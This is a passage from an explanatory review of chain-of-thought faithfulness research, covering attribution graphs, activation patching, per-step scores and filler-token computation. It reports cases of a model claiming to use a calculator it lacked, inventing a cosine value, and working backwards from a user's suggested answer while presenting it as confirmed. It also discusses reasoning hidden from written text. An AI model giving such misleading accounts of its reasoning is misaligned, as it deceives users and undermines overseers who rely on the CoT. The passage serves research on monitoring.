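In each of the three chain-of-thought examples, the model had to find a number, multiply it by 5 and round the result down to a whole number (its "floor"). The prompt asked it to think step by step but briefly. In two of the examples, the user added "I worked it out by hand and got 4".

| Question | User's answer | Number the model wrote | Model's answer | Correct answer |
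|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor(5 × √0.64) | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | none | −0.8939 | −5 | 3 |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 |

Each graph traces the token "8" after the decimal point. In the square root example, features for "64" and for taking square roots led to a feature for "the square root of 64 is 8", which led to a "say 8" feature. So the model did take a square root when it wrote that √0.64 = 0.8.

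In the second example, the model wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. It gave a negative answer, but the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755. The graph showed no calculation, only what looked like a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making claims without caring whether they are true. This is the weakest of the three findings because it relies on not finding a calculation in an incomplete graph. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have done some computation they couldn't see, such as favouring certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

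In the third example, the graph ran from the user's 4, together with a 5, through features for dividing by 5 to "4/5 → 0.8" and then "say 8". The model had worked out which number gives 4 when multiplied by 5, then did that multiplication and told the user it confirmed their calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The cosine happens to round to 0.8, but the final answer requires more than one decimal place of precision.

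*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports five tests of the third graph. In each one, the researchers set a group of features in the original model to minus five times their usual values. The probability of an 8 fell from 67% to 9% or less every time. In three of the tests, the most likely digit became 4, as expected if the model still used the user's answer but no longer divided it by 5. Minus five times the usual value is a large change, so the tests, like Cox's steering, don't measure how much the features normally matter.

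The simplest test needs no graph. Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user claimed to have found:

| User's answer | Cosine the model wrote | Final answer | Square root the model wrote | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The model's cosine followed the user's answer every time, while its square root never did. When the user suggested 3, the model's final answer was correct, although it gave the cosine as 0.6. A test of final answers alone would have missed the problem. A test of whether the CoT mentions the hint might also miss it, because the model mentioned the user's answer but presented it as confirmed by its own working.

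### What the graphs isolate

Each graph explains one token in the middle of the CoT, so it is mainly evidence about the computation that produces the CoT. Editing a CoT, as Tan did, can't provide this evidence.

For the square root, the model did the calculation its text describes. For the unaided cosine, it apparently produced the value −0.8939 without calculating it. It then multiplied that value by 5, got exactly the right result, −4.4695, and rounded down to −5. It's hard to see where −4.4695 could have come from except the invented value already in the text. So the answer probably did depend on the CoT, even though the CoT gave a false account of where the cosine value came from.

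When the model worked backwards, its "5" features received input from both the 5 in the question and the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which the model had already written in its CoT. Producing the 8 was therefore partly CoT-dependent, because the written plan helped the model find a number that would fit.

The graph doesn't show how the model reached its final 4. It may have calculated 5 × 0.8 from its written text, or it may have taken the 4 directly from the user, in which case the processing that determined the answer was CoT-independent. Both routes lead to the same answer, as in the earlier example about the language of Paris, and changing the user's answer changes both. A better test would keep the user's 4, change the written 0.8 to 0.6, and check whether the model finished with 3 or 4.

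Haiku also worked backwards when it wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in that line, making it lead naturally to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for a different final word at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues see the poem and the cosine as two cases of a model choosing its next words to suit a later goal. If they are right, a model can write an argument towards a fixed conclusion with the same planning it uses to rhyme, and doesn't need a special mechanism for deception.

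### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku can also add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. For 36 + 59, the graph had parallel paths. One used rough values of the two numbers to estimate that the sum was "near 92". Another used only the last digits, and a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two results gave 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a final 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit it would get from adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. There is better evidence that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for either final digit shut down the last-digit path and left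 the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, while suppressing the features for the rough values did the reverse.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but the graph contained no carrying step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the explanation differs from the computation because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such examples.

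This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. The first sense of "faithful", in which the answer is a function of the text, doesn't apply here. The explanation can only describe, accurately or inaccurately, how the model reached the answer.

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can follow the steps it describes, which makes the description accurate. If Haiku had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then used those digits to get 95, it would have carried the 1 in its written working, even if it found 6 + 9 internally with the same lookup feature. The addition result is good evidence that a model can misdescribe its hidden computation, but not that models ignore the working they write before they answer.

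### Limits, and what later work added

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also had a clear idea of what they might find in the chain-of-thought examples. The three examples therefore show that a model can compute, guess or work backwards while writing similar-looking steps, but not how often it does each.

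The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. For Haiku, its average normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. The missing part appears in the graphs as error terms, which nobody can interpret or trace back. Even a transcoder with no error could produce the right activations through a different mechanism from the original model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

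The third example has a more specific gap. The method copies the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph can show that information moved from the user's answer to the 8, but not why the model attended to that answer. Lindsey and colleagues call this a notable missing piece. It may matter even more for multiple-choice questions, which most hint experiments use. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the letter back to the right option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add those explanations to the graphs.

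Haiku is an old model by late 2026, and *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* points out that Anthropic hadn't trained it to generate chains of thought. The results may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. Checking whether they do is slow, because each graph explains only one token. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and a reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

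Other researchers can now do some of that checking themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces these graphs for models with downloadable weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

Later methods also work with larger pieces of text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each written reasoning step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. Tracing only selected tokens makes long texts more manageable, but it could miss the token where the model's computation differed from what it wrote.

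*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) includes a graph that looks more like CoT-independent processing than any of the Haiku examples. A model got a competition mathematics problem wrong even though its prompt contained a chain of reasoning. Very little of its preference for the wrong token came from that reasoning, and most came from internal biases, especially ones connected with the marker that opens every text. The paper concludes that a built-in bias towards the wrong token outweighed the steps, not that the model had misread them. This is one example, and the graph only estimates how much each token contributed. If the estimate is right, the model should still give the wrong answer when the reasoning is replaced with other text of the same length.

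## Measuring how much of the answer passes through the written steps

An attribution graph explains one token of one answer. Other researchers have tried to measure with a single number how much of an answer depends on the CoT. The direct and indirect effects defined earlier do this by swapping texts. Activation patching swaps activations inside the network, so researchers can keep the words the same and change only what the model has computed at their positions.

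### Patching the positions of the CoT

Researchers save activations from one run and paste them into another, as in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" are pasted into "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the pasted activations carried enough information to change it.

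To study a CoT, researchers can run the model with and without the written reasoning, then patch activations from one run into the other. Copying activations from the run without reasoning into the CoT's positions tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for the answer. Copying activations from the CoT into the run without reasoning tests whether they are sufficient to produce it. The two tests can give different results because, when a model can reach "French" from either its memory or its text, each source is sufficient but neither is necessary.

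In the earlier example of 347 × 28, suppose the model, with its CoT in context, gives 9716 a probability of 0.97 (the probabilities here are invented). Researchers then overwrite the activations at the CoT's positions with activations from a run without reasoning, and the probability falls to 0.20. Overwriting any part of a prompt may lower the probability somewhat, so as a control they overwrite the same number of positions outside the CoT, and the probability falls to 0.80. Most of the first drop therefore seems to be specific to the CoT.

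The result also depends on where the replacement activations come from. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the altered prompt essentially defines the task that patching measures. A patch from a CoT with different numbers removes only the original numbers, while a patch from a prompt with no CoT also removes the plan, the layout and any sign that the model is in the middle of a calculation.

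### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, turned this comparison into a score. Let Δ_cot be the fall in the log-probability of a fixed answer when they patch the CoT's positions, and Δ_ctrl the fall when they patch an equally large random set of other positions. They count any rise as 0. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) and the bypass score are then

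CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

Bypass = 1 − CMI

A tiny minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero. The first row below uses the multiplication example, and the other two show the index's values in extreme cases.

| Probability before patching | After patching the CoT | After the control patch | CMI | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
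| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, patching the CoT has little effect, yet the index is at its maximum because the control patch has even less. The researchers set a threshold to screen out very small effects like this. In the third row, patching the CoT ruins the answer, but so does patching anything else, so the index is 0. A bypass score of 1 therefore means that patching the CoT did no more harm than patching other text, not that the whole answer bypassed the CoT.

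The main pilot ran eight prompts on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. The table gives the index averaged over the model's layers.

| Question | Reasoning in the prompt | CMI | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (23 + 17) × 3 | Right | 0.080 | 0.920 |
| (15 − 7) × 4 | Right | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| (9 + 8) × 2 | Wrong (38) | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Who is the oldest of three people? | Right | 0.367 | 0.633 |
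| The same question | Wrong (Bob) | 0.564 | 0.436 |
| Which mislabelled box holds which fruit? | Right | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Which country is Paris the capital of? | Right | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| The same question | Wrong (Paraguay) | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models usually bypass their written steps, and that they probably compute answers in a separate circuit while writing plausible text. Eight prompts are far too few to support these conclusions, and the researchers didn't trace any such circuit. The two question-answering items also use the same question.

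The Paraguay item shows the problem most clearly. The reasoning in it is that Paris sounds like Paraguay and so must be in South America. The only obvious reason for a model to favour "Paraguay" is the argument in the prompt, so an answer that bypassed the text should have been "France". But the experiment scored the fixed answer "Paraguay", and the control patches had a large effect on that answer in some layers. The 0 may therefore be like the third row of the invented table.

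The prompts are another problem. The researchers wrote the reasoning, so the test doesn't show how the model uses its own. Every prompt in their appendix, with or without reasoning, also ends with "Final answer:" and the answer. The patch to the CoT stops before that line, so the model could copy the answer from it, as Garcia's models did. The baseline probabilities are also strange. After reading that Paris is the capital of France, the model gave "France" a log-probability of −12.3, about five in a million. The experiment may have measured the chance of the model writing the answer a second time, straight after the first. If so, we can learn little from the index about how the model reached the answer.

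Averaging over layers also hides some of the effect. Two of the three arithmetic items and two of the three logic items reportedly reached an index of 1.0 somewhere in the network.

The follow-up tests have similar weaknesses. On ten TruthfulQA questions, the index never rose above 0.01, but for this test the researchers replaced the CoT's activations with random noise instead of activations from a run without reasoning. They also found high bypass on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, in both Qwen and DialoGPT-large. Microsoft trained DialoGPT on Reddit conversations and released it in 2019, before researchers began prompting models to reason in steps. If a model can't use written reasoning, its answers won't depend on it, and finding this is only weak evidence about models that can.

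A retitled version, *Bypassing the Rationale*, focuses on the patching test and extends it to the Phi models. The first version gave equal space to a detector for suspicious wording in CoTs and called its index "CoT-mediated influence".

Chen, Hu and colleagues report evidence pointing the opposite way in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They separated the influence of the reasoning text from the model's own leanings on questions where people disagree about the label, and found that the content of the CoT accounted for 99% of the variance in final accuracy. They studied models trained to write long CoTs, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier findings, but it does suggest that near-total bypass of the CoT isn't true of language models in general.

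### A score for each step

A single index for the whole CoT can't show which steps matter. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score every sentence separately in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They change the text instead of the activations, usually by shifting the numbers in a step up or down by 1, 2 or 3. Then they stop the model right after that step, add "The final result is", and record the model's confidence in the answer it originally gave after the full CoT.

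They do this twice. The necessity test changes the step while leaving the earlier steps intact. The sufficiency test changes the numbers in all the earlier steps and compares the model's confidence with and without the change to the step itself. If N and S are the resulting changes in confidence, the True-Thinking Score (TTS) is

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

Suppose the model works out that 347 × 28 = 9716 and then checks it with 350 × 28 − 3 × 28. If someone alters only the check, the model's confidence in the answer falls from 0.98 to 0.97, because the earlier working still supports it. If they alter the earlier working instead, confidence is 0.61, and if both are altered it is 0.06. The check's score is the average of the two differences it makes, ½ (0.01 + 0.55) = 0.28. The necessity test alone would have made the check look useless. In a post about the work, Zhao and colleagues call this an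 "or" step, because either the check or the earlier working is enough to support the answer. An "and" step contributes only together with other steps. Under this formula, a step can score at most 0.5 if it has no effect once the other steps are wrong, even if the answer depends on it completely.

They call steps with a substantial effect *true-thinking* and steps with almost none *decorative*. The score is continuous, but they usually count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or below. There is no matching cutoff for true-thinking steps. They tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the CoT for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of the steps on AIME problems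 scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

Some of the checks that models write seem to be decorative, meaning that they have almost no effect on the answer. For example, one model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then wrote a line verifying the result. Altering the numbers in that line changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

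But a step can also get a low score because the test measures only its effect on an immediate answer, not its effect on what the model writes next. Suppose the first line of a CoT is "347 × 20 = 6940". If the experimenter asks for the answer straight after it, the model has to do the rest of the calculation silently and probably gives the answer, 9716, a low probability whether or not the line was altered. The step therefore gets a low score, even though the later lines, and so the final answer, may depend entirely on 6940. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average and why most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

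Macar and colleagues measure that second effect by removing a step and letting the model continue. The model often writes the missing step again later, so they resampled until similar content no longer came back. Measured this way, planning statements had large effects. A test that stops right after a plan might well lead researchers to judge the plan decorative.

Removing many steps at once gives some support for the score. Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. The low-scoring steps therefore weren't merely backing each other up. However, the remaining half may still include the line that states the result. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened CoTs, and it then used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 with the same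 88% accuracy. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it's a third.)

They also looked for a difference inside the models. They averaged the activations of high-scoring steps and of zero-scoring steps, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. When a distilled Qwen model had ignored an altered step, steering along this direction turned its right answer into a wrong one in up to 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random direction. The evidence is weaker for steering the other way, to make models ignore a step that had misled them. This corrected 54.5% of a small Nemotron model's wrong answers on the same problems, but random directions corrected 45.5%, so almost any disturbance seems able to break the influence of a bad step.

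### Moving one activation into a run without reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched in the other direction. They had a model solve a school math problem from GSM8K in writing and saved its activations. Then they gave it the same problem and told it to answer with only the final number. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the last position of this prompt with the saved activations from a single chain-of-thought token, and let the model continue.

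| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a CoT | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy without a CoT | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems solved by at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row is less remarkable than it looks, even though it includes problems that the model had got wrong with a CoT, because a problem counts as solved if any one patch gives the right number. Patches were tried for every token of the CoT at about half of the layers, which makes about 2,400 attempts per problem for a CoT of 150 tokens in a model with 32 layers. A typical patch worked between a fifth and a third of the time, depending on the layer.

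It's also unclear what information the patches carried. After many of them, Llama didn't follow the instruction and wrote out new reasoning. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full CoT, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, hardly better than the 8.7% with no patch. Activations from verbs worked better than those from numbers, and activations from early in the CoT worked better than later ones. With enough room to write, the best single combination of position and layer, which came from the first quarter of the CoT, solved 80% of the problems.

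The patched activations seem to make the model start reasoning again, rather than give it a hidden solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the activations matters by replacing successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% still worked. But a random vector contains neither the solution nor a cue to reason in steps. Activations from the CoT of a different problem would be a better control, because they would keep the cue and remove the solution. If those patches worked nearly as well, the model must have reasoned its way to the answer from the question, which was still in the prompt.

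*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a design that avoids this ambiguity. It copies one attention head's output at a CoT token into a run without a CoT, at the position right after "The answer is", and measures the next-token probabilities. The model has no room to write new reasoning there, so a shift towards the right answer has to come more directly from the patched output.

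### Features shared by runs with and without a CoT

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, the study of shared features described earlier, measures something else again. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, much like the transcoder behind Anthropic's graphs. The researchers find the features that are active at the answer position both with and without a CoT, subtract them from the run *without* a CoT, and measure how far the probability p of the answer falls:

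Δp = p(before) − p(after removing the shared features)

The shared features accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing further features that were active only in the direct run made almost no difference. But overlap alone predicted Δp poorly. Questions with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than questions in general to show an above-median Δp. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score could also change by as much as 0.3 from one layer to the next.

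The paper treats a high Δp as evidence of a faithful CoT, but Δp could also be high when none of the answer passed through the text. If a model worked out the answer directly from the question, without using what it had written, it would do much the same thing in both runs. The features would then overlap, and removing them would ruin the answer. The researchers also used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a CoT, and these are the questions where it is least likely to have needed one. Δp therefore measures whether the two runs rely on similar internal concepts, rather than whether the written steps mediate the answer.

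This may explain an apparent conflict over model size. Within a model family, larger models generally had a higher Δp, so the paper describes them as more faithful. But Lanham and colleagues described larger models as less faithful, because their answers changed less often without the CoT. Both results would follow if larger models can work out more of the answers directly.

### How a measurement can change what it measures

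Researchers who use any of these scores assume that the rest of the network works as usual when they change one part of it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*, using GPT-OSS-20B and sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the CoT included the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed one or both copies of 511, for instance to 611, and checked whether the model's next sum changed to match.

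| What they changed | How often the next sum followed the change |
|---|---|
| The first 511 | 9.4% |
| The second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The model's next number depended on the text every time, provided the two copies agreed. When they disagreed, the model usually used something else, perhaps the original numbers in the question. Altering only the second copy, which is the obvious choice, would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model mostly ignores this step. The same thing happened at the end of the CoT, where the model states the total twice. Changing only the last statement never changed the answer, but changing both did so 99.2% of the time.

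Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects the mismatch and attends less to the altered number. To test this, they saved attention patterns from unaltered runs on other sums and made the model use them while processing an altered run. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. With attention patterns saved from altered runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention patterns was not enough to cause the increase. The model apparently relies on the written number in an ordinary run, but relies on it much less when the number has been altered.

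The 21.1% figure shows what happens when the model can compensate, and the 73.3% figure shows what happens when its attention can't adjust, so neither is the single correct figure. Forcing attention is a large intervention, and the experiment used simple sums in CoTs that the researchers had standardized. Kang and colleagues also point to earlier work on the opposite error, in which a patch activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and makes an unimportant component look important.

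Two methods can disagree even if nothing compensates for the intervention, because "the CoT" can refer to different things in each. Editing the text replaces only the written word, while patching a CoT position also replaces whatever the model has worked out there from the question.

A model could compute a sum internally at the CoT positions, regardless of which words are there. Patching those positions would destroy the sum, so the mediation index could be high. Changing the numbers in the text would leave the sum intact, so every step could get a True-Thinking Score close to zero. Both scores would be correct, because the answer would depend on the positions and not on the words. Replacing the words with the same number of meaningless tokens would show whether a model works this way.

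## Replacing the reasoning with meaningless tokens

Researchers test whether a model uses the token positions in its CoT for computation while ignoring the words by replacing the words with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. They then check whether the model does better than when it has to answer immediately. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain a hint or a partial result. It only gives the model more positions in which to work on the question before answering, and any such work is CoT-independent.

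### More room but no more steps

Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of dependent steps an ordinary transformer can do in sequence. Information can move from the question to the filler and on to the answer, but each move takes it up a layer. A network with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 dependent steps, however many filler tokens it is given.

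Written reasoning removes this limit, since each sampled token returns a result to the first layer. If the network has L layers and the model gets k tokens before it answers, the longest possible chain is

- with written reasoning: L × (k + 1) layers
- with filler: L layers

For 60 layers and 100 tokens, that is 6,060 layers against 60. A dot can't restart the chain, because it is the same dot whatever the model has just computed. (Researchers call the longest chain that avoids readable text the opaque serial depth.)

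To multiply 347 × 28, a model can work out 347 × 20 and 347 × 8 in parallel at different token positions, but it can't add them until it has both. Filler tokens provide more positions for the parallel work. The post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* describes filler as making a model's layers larger, and a chain of thought as adding layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a slightly idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers and plenty of filler can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if they can grow wider for longer inputs. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ excludes some basic problems that a transformer can solve with a long enough CoT, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. Svete, Merrill and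 colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that such results also hold for the kind of attention that real models use. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler still helps within this limit, by letting fixed-depth transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

Extra width can sometimes make up for missing depth. If a second step depends on a first step with only five possible results, a model can carry out the second step for all five at once and discard the four results it doesn't need. A single step may also need fewer layers when the model spreads it over many positions. One commenter argues that filler does add depth by some definitions, because adding N numbers in pairs takes about log₂ N rounds and attention can add up values from every position at once. But this depth grows slowly,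 and 1,000 tokens add only about ten rounds.

### No gain in 2023, and a task built for dots

In one of their 2023 tests, Lanham and colleagues replaced each CoT with a string of dots, varying its length from zero to that of the longest CoT they had sampled for that question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. For this model, the benefit of a real CoT therefore seems to have come from its content.

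*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, though GPT-4 improved on some tasks. A commenter on the post argued that filler shouldn't help at all, since meaningless text can't tell a model anything about the question, and suggested that the odd-looking input had made GPT-4 treat the question as harder. Although filler adds no information, it does add computation, which a model may need in order to use the information already in the question.

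Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether transformers can use filler tokens at all. They used a task, 3SUM, that suits parallel computation. The model reads a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both sums end in 0.

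The model can divide this work among the dots. At one dot, it adds 73 and 27 to get 90, and at other dots it adds the other pairs. In the next layer, attention at each dot checks the list for a string that cancels that dot's sum, and here 10 cancels 90. The model then only has to check whether any dot had a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it scored 100% with dots. Without them, it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without dots.

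The model needed specific training to use the dots. Half of its examples had dots, and the other half had a written CoT that listed the sum of every pair, which is the same calculation the model has to do when it uses the dots. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than with no filler. When they mixed the dots with CoTs in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, the model didn't learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

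Ordinary text contains few examples of the first kind of CoT, so a language model seemed unlikely to learn to use filler from it. Pfau and colleagues concluded that current models probably would not benefit from filler, but thought larger ones might.

### Recent models gain without special training

That conclusion is now out of date. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) told models to answer math problems immediately with just a number. Each prompt contained the problem alone, the problem followed by a line of filler counting up from 1, or several copies of the problem. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% with the problem alone, 51.0% when the filler counted to 300, and 51.2% when the problem appeared five times. The table gives some results for generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

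| Model | Problem only | Counting to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4 are small enough to be noise, and GPT-5.2 clearly gained only from repeats. Filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse here, yet on the competition problems it raised the same model's accuracy from 46.1% to 53.3%. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems with repeats. Anthropic released it in March 2024, a month before Pfau and colleagues published their paper. (Greenblatt has no filler results for it.)

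In Greenblatt's tests with Opus 4.5, the improvement came from the filler tokens themselves, not from encouraging the model to try harder by telling it that filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Telling the model to expect filler but including none gave an accuracy of 45.8%, almost the same as the original 45.2%. Including filler but calling it a distraction gave 51.1%. Dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well as counting.

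Copies of the problem contain no reasoning, but they are a less clean test than filler because they have meaning. When the model processes the start of the first copy, it has no access to the rest of the problem. From the first word of the second copy, it can use the whole problem. This might explain why repeating the problem helped some models that filler didn't help.

### What happens at the filler positions

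In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither specially trained on filler. They used tasks with a known intermediate value, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The gain for DeepSeek V3 is far larger than any Greenblatt measured for that model, so the size of the gain clearly depends on the task.

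When a question required adding two facts, translating the activations into words showed the first fact at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by applying activation patching to pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. They copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question into the other. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Since the dots were the same in both runs, the change must have come from what the model had computed at their positions.

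They also compared filler with a written CoT on the systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With a written CoT, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is only a visual comparison on one task, but it fits the theory that filler spreads a single pass over more positions, while a written CoT lets the model start a new pass from each result.

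Filler placed *before* the question gave no benefit on these tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found much the same with Claude Opus 4.5 on four-digit multiplication. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6. The prompt is equally odd in both cases, so its oddness can't explain the difference. However, the model can't work on the question at positions that come before it.

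But not every gain comes from computation on the question at the filler positions. On multiplication with no worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues found that adding counting tokens as filler raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention spread over the rest of the prompt.

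Filler can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to computation. When the filler was lists of animal names, a larger Qwen model's score fell from 90.6% to almost zero because it wrote long outputs instead of short answers. Some apparent gains are inflated. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning, against instructions, in about 90% of its responses. The researchers discarded those responses, and the remaining problems were probably easier.

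### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, researchers ran similar tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which already solved 77.1% of a set of competition math problems without writing anything before answering. None of the roughly 71,000 responses contained hidden reasoning tokens, so the problem with Opus 4.6 doesn't arise. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when counting tokens followed the question.

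| Task | No filler | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Hash (a programming task) | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 |
| Lookup over several steps | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategy with numeric answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

The 12.4-point gain in mathematics (95% interval 10.0 to 14.6) removed more than half of the model's errors. With 1,000 tokens, the gain was 11.6 points, so the benefit had levelled off.

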